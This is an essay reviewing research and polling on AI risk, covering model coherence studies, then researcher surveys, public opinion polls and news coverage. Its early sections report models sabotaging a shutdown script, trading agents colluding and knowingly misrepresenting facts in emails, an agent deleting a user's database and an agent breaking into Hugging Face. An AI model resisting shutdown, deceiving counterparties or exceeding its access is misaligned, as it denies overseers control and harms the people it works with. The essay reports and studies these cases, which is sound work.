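It would have been useful to test whether a reminder of Jason Lemkin's instruction, given just before the command, would have stopped the agent that wiped his database. If so, the deletion was probably a lapse. The writer considers such lapses the most pressing danger because companies are already giving careless agents access to important systems, so a finding that errors are incoherent is not reassuring.

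### Follow-up experiments

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They found that larger models were more consistent by most conventional measures, the opposite of the trend reported in the original paper. They also argued that a perfectly coherent model can give varied answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference between the options.

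Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models problems to solve and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked much like the resistance that Steve Omohundro had predicted in 2008. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then made it clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and most of the resistance disappeared. A model determined to survive would presumably have ignored the clarification. The first result is still worrying, because people often give ambiguous instructions.

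Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that they thought left little room for ambiguity or indifference, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, on a scale where an even split between two positions would count as 2. The test was designed to flag only glaring contradictions, so the result doesn't prove that the models are coherent in general, but it suggests that some of the incoherence in earlier studies came from the questions.

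Reasoning may also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, so nothing else about the models differed. On the GPQA questions, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65 per cent of the time without reasoning and 77 per cent with it. The match rate rose in all ten comparisons, across five tests.

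This result need not contradict the finding about length, because the two studies measured different things. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Althoubi's measure also ignores right answers. If a model gives the right answer five times and the same wrong answer five times, its errors are perfectly consistent by Althoubi's measure, but its incoherence is 0.5 by the formula in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

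*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam, and its results point in the opposite direction from Althoubi's. When a question contained a red herring, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while models that reasoned wavered between answers. Althoubi's comparison is cleaner because it kept the model the same and changed only the reasoning mode, but it covered just one family of models.

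Reading a model's written reasoning is a more direct way to look for intent. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between AI agents that did business with one another. In 218 cases, an email looked misaligned and the reasoning behind it was available. The reasoning explicitly confirmed bad intent in 33 of these cases (15 per cent), many of which involved collusion. Another 69 emails had looked harmless, but the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. So at least some of the agents' false statements were not blunders. The other 85 per cent of the emails that looked misaligned are harder to interpret, because the agent may have been confused or may not have written down its intention.

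Researchers have also deliberately tried to make systems with wrong goals, by retraining ordinary models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Graham and colleagues found that these models are usually inconsistent. One, which other researchers had trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on details from Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Such models are poor stand-ins for a capable machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Better stand-ins may be possible, because mixing ordinary data into the retraining made two other models, which had learned a political slant, as consistent as the original.

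## What AI researchers have said in surveys

The best evidence on whether AI researchers suddenly became afraid of capable machines in 2023 is a series of surveys that used the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. News coverage that year gave the impression that they had. Geoffrey Hinton and a few other famous people did speak up, but their statements don't show what thousands of less famous researchers thought.

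In an earlier survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to 549 people about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They got 170 replies (31 per cent). Most groups' median date for an even chance of such a machine fell around 2040 to 2050, the range that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) quotes from Bostrom's book. But people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave an average 24 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run result, while a group of the field's most cited researchers gave 8 per cent, so the average across the whole survey depends heavily on how many people from each group replied.

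### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the later series of surveys. In 2016 and 2022, she and her team wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results.

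These surveys defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their dates are therefore not comparable with Müller and Bostrom's. Participants had to assume that such machines would exist one day, then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

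| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came between the last two surveys. Over that period, the date by which researchers expected powerful machines moved 13 years closer, but the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome did not change. The mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 probably doesn't explain these results, because people from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

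Researchers' views on safety changed more before ChatGPT than after it. Between 2016 and 2022, the median chance they gave of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 per cent. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 to 68 per cent over the same period, then only to 70 per cent in 2023. Researchers also began to take Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced machine will give you exactly what you ask for, not what you want, more seriously. By 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though researchers generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

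This should not all be credited to the competence view. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so someone who wanted fewer biased risk scores could have given the same answer as someone who feared superintelligence. The COMPAS controversy, *Gender Shades* and the crash in Tempe, all between 2016 and 2022, gave researchers reasons to worry about AI's failures as well.

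The 5 per cent figure has also not held in every survey. Another team's 2019 survey, which again drew on NeurIPS and ICML authors, asked about long-run outcomes and found a median of 2 per cent for "extremely bad".

The dates depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year put the 50 percent chance 17 years away, while those asked for the chances for particular years put it 34 years away. The answer was 2047 when the question was when machines would be able to do every task, but 2116 when it was about every occupation, although the two events seem nearly identical. The shift since 2022 is still informative because the wording of each question stayed the same.

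In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics.

### Extinction and misinformation in 2023

Each participant in the 2023 survey also received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One of the other versions added a cause, and the other added a time limit.

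| Outcome | Replies | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet respondents rated it slightly more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap of four percentage points could be chance. It moved the median from 5 to 10 per cent because people tend to answer in round numbers. An outcome may also seem more likely when the question gives a cause. Either way, the answers look like rough impressions, and the difference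 between 5 and 10 per cent is not very meaningful.

Far more people were worried about misinformation. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 participants eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. Eighty-six per cent said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion, 73 per cent each for dangerous groups making powerful tools and for authoritarian rulers controlling their people, and 71 per cent for worsening inequality.

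None of those five scenarios depends on AI being incompetent. A deepfake does harm because the software works, so the 86 per cent mostly feared misuse. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by the share of respondents who reported extreme concern, bias came sixth and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

### One worry each

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It was part of a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. People answered the question in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories.

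Malicious use came first, with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). Existential risk got 3.4 per cent.

This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. Here is an invented group of 100 researchers who would produce both results.

| Researchers | Chance they give to extinction from AI | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Jobs, bias or hype |
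| 15 | 5% | Misinformation |
| 42 | 10% | Criminals or misinformation |
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |

In this group, the median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, and 45 per cent of people put it at 10 per cent or more, but only 3 per cent name extinction as their greatest worry. The 42 people in the third row think extinction is a real possibility, but they expect criminals to use AI this year, and that comes to mind first when they are asked for a single worry.

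The 42 does seem a little odd. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is 800 million deaths on average, so anyone who multiplied probability by harm would name extinction. We can't tell from the surveys whether people choose their worries some other way or whether many who write "10 per cent" don't believe it. A similar pattern appeared in the 2023 survey, where the same pool of researchers gave extinction sizeable probabilities but still put misinformation well ahead of badly set goals.

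The UCL result is easy to overstate. Intelligibberish's headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), is wrong because someone whose greatest worry is unemployment may also worry about extinction. The UCL team overstated its result in a similar way in the title of its own article, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Researchers also gave their answers nearly two years before the paper came out in March 2026, when OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model.

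### The quarrel over method

The AI Impacts survey drew criticism as soon as its 2023 results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that it omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also noted that some of AI Impacts' funders were already concerned about existential risk.

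O'Donovan and colleagues added that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They preferred to ask what worried people now.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the objection that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team offered payment, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. More tellingly, people who had thought little or very little about those effects still gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction.

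A rough calculation supports AI Impacts on this point. If researchers who give extinction at least a 10 per cent chance were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, an observed share of 45 per cent would mean a true share of 29 per cent, which is much lower but still too large to call a fringe opinion.

AI Impacts also argued that its response rate was better than UCL's, at 15 per cent against 4 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, give their rate as 7.6 per cent. The two UCL figures differ mostly because 7.6 per cent of the people invited started the survey, while the responses analysed came from about 4 per cent. AI Impacts' 15 per cent also includes people who didn't finish, but 14 per cent of those invited did. By either measure, AI Impacts' response rate was at least about twice UCL's. UCL offered no payment and acknowledged that people interested in such questions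 were probably more likely to answer them.

The objection to the framing is harder to dismiss. If people who have hardly thought about extinction give the same 5 per cent as everyone else, the most worried respondents aren't inflating the figure, but 5 per cent may just be what people write when asked for the probability of something dreadful and uncertain. In another study, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replied that someone who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That seems right for people used to numbers, as AI researchers are, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

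In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Their record is a reason to take the lower figure seriously, although forecasters like them have since badly underestimated AI's progress.

AI Impacts concedes that respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind. The questions also covered permanent "disempowerment", and some respondents wrote in about other disasters. Most headlines simplified the answers by calling them "the risk of extinction".

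### Failure, misuse or loss of control

Most of these surveys don't show whether researchers are more afraid of AI that is too stupid or too capable. In his 2016 poll, Etzioni asked only for a date. In a 2022 survey of researchers who study language technology, 36 per cent thought AI's decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That could mean a faulty missile-warning system or a superintelligence. AI Impacts' basic question about extinction doesn't separate the two dangers either. Its version about control is closest to the view that AI will be too capable, and about half of the people who saw it put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more.

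O'Donovan and colleagues published all their categories, so the UCL answers can be sorted a little further. Some of the categories fit the terms of this debate fairly well.

| Worry | UCL categories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails, or people trust it too much | Bias, performance, overuse, uncritical use | 14.8% |
| People use AI for bad ends | Malicious use, manipulation, fraud | 13.4% |
| AI escapes control or pursues the wrong goal | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |

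An answer could belong to as many as three categories, so these totals may count some people more than once. A few of the assignments are debatable. The table omits "misuse" because the team defined it as incorrect or inappropriate use, which sounds like misplaced trust, but illustrated it with an answer about a powerful tool in the wrong hands. It also omits misinformation, which could come from a propagandist or from a chatbot's mistake.

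Even so, the three groups are close. The well-known figure of 3 per cent covers only one of several labels for a broader worry that up to 12 per cent of researchers put first. The failure of AI systems was also the main concern of only a minority, and many researchers chose something outside the table, such as jobs, privacy, hype or the power of a few companies. One respondent rejected the choice between stupid and clever machines, and feared people who deploy "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

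In another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked from a list of 24 risks the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent.

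"Overreliance and unsafe use", which is close to the incompetence view, came eighth on that list but only 20th when specialists in each risk rated its severity. That gap would make sense if many people see over-trust as common but rarely disastrous. The short period also affects the ranking, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 would have no reason to pick it.

### What separates those who disagree

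Some people who fear superintelligence suspect that colleagues who disagree just haven't heard the arguments. Severin Field tested this in a 2025 survey of people who had worked or published in machine learning. He wrote to 1,090 of them, and about a tenth replied. Intelligibberish reports that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about survival and resources.

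Field found that the least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the argument may have worried people, or people who were already worried may have sought it out. The much larger AI Impacts survey suggests that familiarity makes only a small difference to the probabilities people give. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines put the chance of extinction about as high as those who had barely thought about them, or somewhat higher.

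Expectations about what AI will be able to do seem to matter more. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. But the first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so people who expect very capable machines don't necessarily fear them.

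*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many leading researchers and executives. Language models split each argument about AI into premises and labelled each one as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value. The study then paired optimists with pessimists, looked for premises that couldn't both be true, and set aside any conflict that would disappear once a more basic one was resolved.

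On existential risk, 40 per cent of the basic conflicts were about cause and effect and 26 per cent were about forecasts. Another 19 per cent were about present facts, although these made up 39 per cent of the premises. Only 11 per cent were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

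The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The optimists' most common reply was that nobody has a credible way to build one soon. These are recognisably the positions of Hawking and Brooks in 2014 and 2015. They lead to different predictions, so evidence could in principle change people's minds, which is more encouraging than a clash of values would be.

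The results call for caution because the podcast's host chose the guests, who are not a random sample of researchers. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them. Koçak and colleagues had two people check the results for thirty speakers. They also point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, likewise traced the experts' disagreement to differing views about causes and forecasts.

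### Safety leaders and the latest survey

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates of the danger than other researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, polled attendees. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

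This is useful for finding out what safety leaders think, but it can't show that experts in general have become more afraid. The organisers invited people who had spent their careers on the danger, and few people would do that if they thought it negligible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a more extreme example of selection. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, attendees answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' basic question, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent. The average among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had been 16.2 per cent.

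Forty-three of the 59 safety leaders wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, which is a form of misuse. On average they wanted slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about where extra resources should go, so they may have thought misuse was more neglected rather than more dangerous. One reader of the results complained that prominent people had promoted the same priority in memos circulated to attendees.

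The most recent survey of researchers suggests greater alarm. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent chose faster progress. The questions are too different to measure a change, since a person can want the most advanced models held back and still hope for quick progress elsewhere. But a rise in support for a slowdown would not be surprising after the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from inside Anthropic. It would not necessarily mean that more researchers feared a machine with the wrong goals, because someone worried about hackers or unemployment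 could also favour a slowdown.

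## What the public fears, and whether one fear crowds out another

Pollsters have been asking Americans for more than ten years whether AI threatens the human race. Monmouth University asked 1,005 adults in April 2015, a few months after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had brought the idea into the newspapers, and another 805 in late January 2023. Repeating the question is valuable because long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, as Our World in Data points out. Monmouth University Poll (2023) reports both results.

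| | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |

The margin of error in 2023 was 5.7 percentage points, so the 11-point rise in the first row is probably real. The other rows hardly changed. Monmouth ran the second survey eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT but before GPT-4, the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, so those three later events can't explain the rise. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew from 12 to 35 per cent between the surveys. But in 2023 these people were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, so the 11-point rise doesn't seem to come simply from more people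 following the subject.

Since April 2023, YouGov has similarly asked people in online surveys how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

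YouGov (2023) first asked the question less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, and asked it again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the low point in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives both figures for 2025. Two polls with a margin of error of 4 points each can easily differ by nearly 6 points when opinion hasn't changed, and the rise from March to June 2025 is only just larger than that.

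Concern therefore fell by ten points in the twenty months after the pause letter, while the models were getting much better, so public worry doesn't simply follow what AI can do. Gallup (2026) found a similar dip with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026.

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

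The partisan split probably opened before that summer's events. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) summarises an August 2023 poll of voters that found almost no difference between the parties. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that around March 2026, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans feared that some technology would end the human race.

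Politics probably explains why only liberals became more worried. Better technology doesn't explain the difference, because liberals and conservatives could read about the same models. President Trump has played down fears of AI and treats it as an economic priority, and people often judge a risk partly by who is warning about it. The polls can't confirm this explanation, and some people may also have changed how they describe their politics.

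### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 the share of Americans who seemed to fear AI ranged from under half to more than three quarters, depending on the question.

| Question, 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race (April) | 46% |
| AI poses risks to humanity (May) | 61% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (July, voters) | 70% |
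| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (August, voters) | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |

The May figure comes from a Reuters poll of 4,415 people, reported in HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. These answers are compatible, because someone can believe that AI might threaten humanity one day without being concerned about it, which is how many people regard asteroids. Agreeing that something should be a priority is easier still, since respondents don't have to say what they would give up for it.

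The same problem makes the highest recent figure hard to compare with earlier ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Six months earlier, YouGov had found that 41 per cent feared a technology would end the human race. YouGov's question also covered technologies other than AI, so it should, if anything, have produced the higher figure. Some of the 32-point gap may reflect events between the two polls, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end".

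*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys to see how much wording matters. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent did, while 39 per cent said it does more harm than good. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll had no such option, and 55 per cent expected more harm than good. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

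Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys online, because such samples can be badly biased. In one, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but in a survey that recruited people at random, only 3 per cent did. YouGov's polls are the kind Roser excluded, but their method stayed broadly the same, so the series on extinction is a better guide to changes in worry than to how many Americans are worried at any one time.

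People also give answers that seem hard to reconcile. In October 2025, 61 per cent of Americans told YouGov it was likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. An article reporting this result was headlined *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (Android Central, 2025). Someone like Alan Bundy, who thought a stupid machine was the most likely to start a nuclear war, could reasonably hold both beliefs. More likely, many people had never had to make their answers consistent.

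The British writer M. F. Robbins called the AI apocalypse a worry of the elite, which is at best partly true of America. Ordinary Americans share the worry, but they tend to put other dangers first. In April 2023, YouGov found at least four possible causes of extinction that concerned more people than AI did. When a YouGov survey in August 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent climate change.

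### Mistakes, misuse and jobs

Few pollsters ask directly whether people fear that AI will fail. YouGov's June 2025 survey came closest. Half of Americans had little or no trust in AI to give accurate information, up from 43 per cent in March, and 57 per cent had little or no trust in it to make unbiased decisions. These answers measure distrust, which is not quite the same as fear, because someone who expects a chatbot to be wrong and checks what it writes is in little danger from it.

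In Monmouth's 2023 survey, 64 per cent of respondents thought it a bad idea to let robotic nurses diagnose patients and decide when to give them medicine, and 58 per cent opposed letting machines make safety decisions at a nuclear power plant. Both figures were within two points of those for 2015. Monmouth did not ask whether people who disliked robotic nurses feared a wrong dose or just wanted a human being at the bedside.

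More people worry about misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing harm. This is the most useful question in these polls because it separates misuse from a danger close to the competence view. But people who chose agents could have imagined one that blunders, and the poll had no option for people who worried mainly about faulty software. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and would rather slow development than stop it.

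People also feared the misuse of AI before chatbots became famous. In a 2022 survey listed by AI Impacts, 78 per cent of respondents were concerned about people using AI for malicious purposes. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 63 per cent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, but only 16 per cent about the end of the human race.

Many people seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. But in YouGov's polls, the share of workers who worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35 per cent from July 2023 to June 2025. The share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025.

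In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), 400 American voters and 120 AI experts rated how likely each of 18 dangers was and how much damage it would do. Both groups thought existential dangers much less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. That may explain why extinction worries most of the public but still ranks well down the list. The voters considered AI's dangers both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, though the expert sample was small because only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 invited agreed to take part.

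Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk had not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the story involves them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages work. Their result doesn't show which dangers are real.

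### Before and after the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation gave pollsters a chance to see whether events change opinion. Any before-and-after comparison has to use the dates of the interviews, because the results can come out months later.

| 2026 | Event or poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 23 March | Quinnipiac | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives |
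| 4 to 11 May | Gallup | 39% think AI does more harm than good |
| 22 to 28 June | Pew | 52% more concerned than excited about AI |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its agent broke into Hugging Face | |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation | |
| 13 to 15 September | Public First | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| 18 to 21 September | YouGov | 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
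| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives |

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers Public First's poll, and the party figures are from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Pew published figures on the growing gap between Democrats and Republicans on 16 September, when Coxon's eight-day-old warning was still in the news. But it had finished its interviews more than three weeks before OpenAI's admission, so the figures don't measure a response to either event. Pew's longer trend also doesn't suggest a recent surge in concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023,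 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the best before-and-after comparison in the table, because the pollster asked it in both March and September. The answers were nearly the same, which is some evidence that the summer's events did not change how Americans felt about AI in general. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since an agent that breaks into a technology company might make someone more afraid for humanity without changing what they expect from AI at work or at home.

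The September polls on extinction can't show a rise by themselves, because the figures may have been just as high in June. YouGov's series is longer but has wide gaps. If concern had grown one point a month after June 2025, it would have been 15 points higher by September 2026 even if no agent had escaped and nobody had resigned. Concern rose six points between March and June 2025 without any comparable event.

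Even two perfectly matched polls, from the weeks before and after Coxon's post, would not settle the matter. An election campaign was under way, people were reading about layoffs and data centres, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had lived through the same September without the AI news. A better study would interview the same people twice and compare those who had heard of the break-in with those who hadn't, though it would still have to allow for other differences between people who follow AI news and people who don't. Polls taken within two weeks of a shock also can't show whether people have changed their minds lastingly or are only briefly frightened.

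Public First found that only 26 per cent of Americans agreed with critics who had accused AI companies of using talk of doom as marketing. About half thought the AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them.

### What the newspapers printed

The public learns about AI's dangers mostly from the news. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, and Ethan Fast searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). They found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

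Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But workers marked this concern only 231 times in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph even if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule for military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not belong in that category.

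Coverage of AI as a whole began to rise sharply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz note that this followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel's meeting at Asilomar. The boom was already years old by 2014, so Hawking, Musk and Nick Bostrom did not start it, although they probably changed what the coverage was about. From 2010 to 2015, "doomsday" and "driverless vehicles" were among the keywords most closely associated with articles on AI.

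The study can't trace the incompetence view in the same way, because its list of concerns had no entry for machines that make mistakes. The nearest entries were for machines that lack ethics and for a field that progresses too slowly, a worry that was more common in the past. If people discussed biased software or misread scans more in those years, this method would have missed the change.

A more recent count uses better categories. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every harm that an article attributed to AI, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Of the six groups they sorted the harms into, societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, risks from harmful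 content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones.

The period includes the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction, so news of extinction should have ranked higher if it had crowded out news of other harms. However, the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 30, and paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from retrieving about three quarters of the articles they wanted. The count also ends almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

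People who only skim newspaper headlines could come away thinking the main danger of AI is that it is too capable, even though the articles are mostly about other problems. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, describe a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo of headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage grew and became more negative, and it often presented AI as autonomous and beyond human control.

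### The distraction argument

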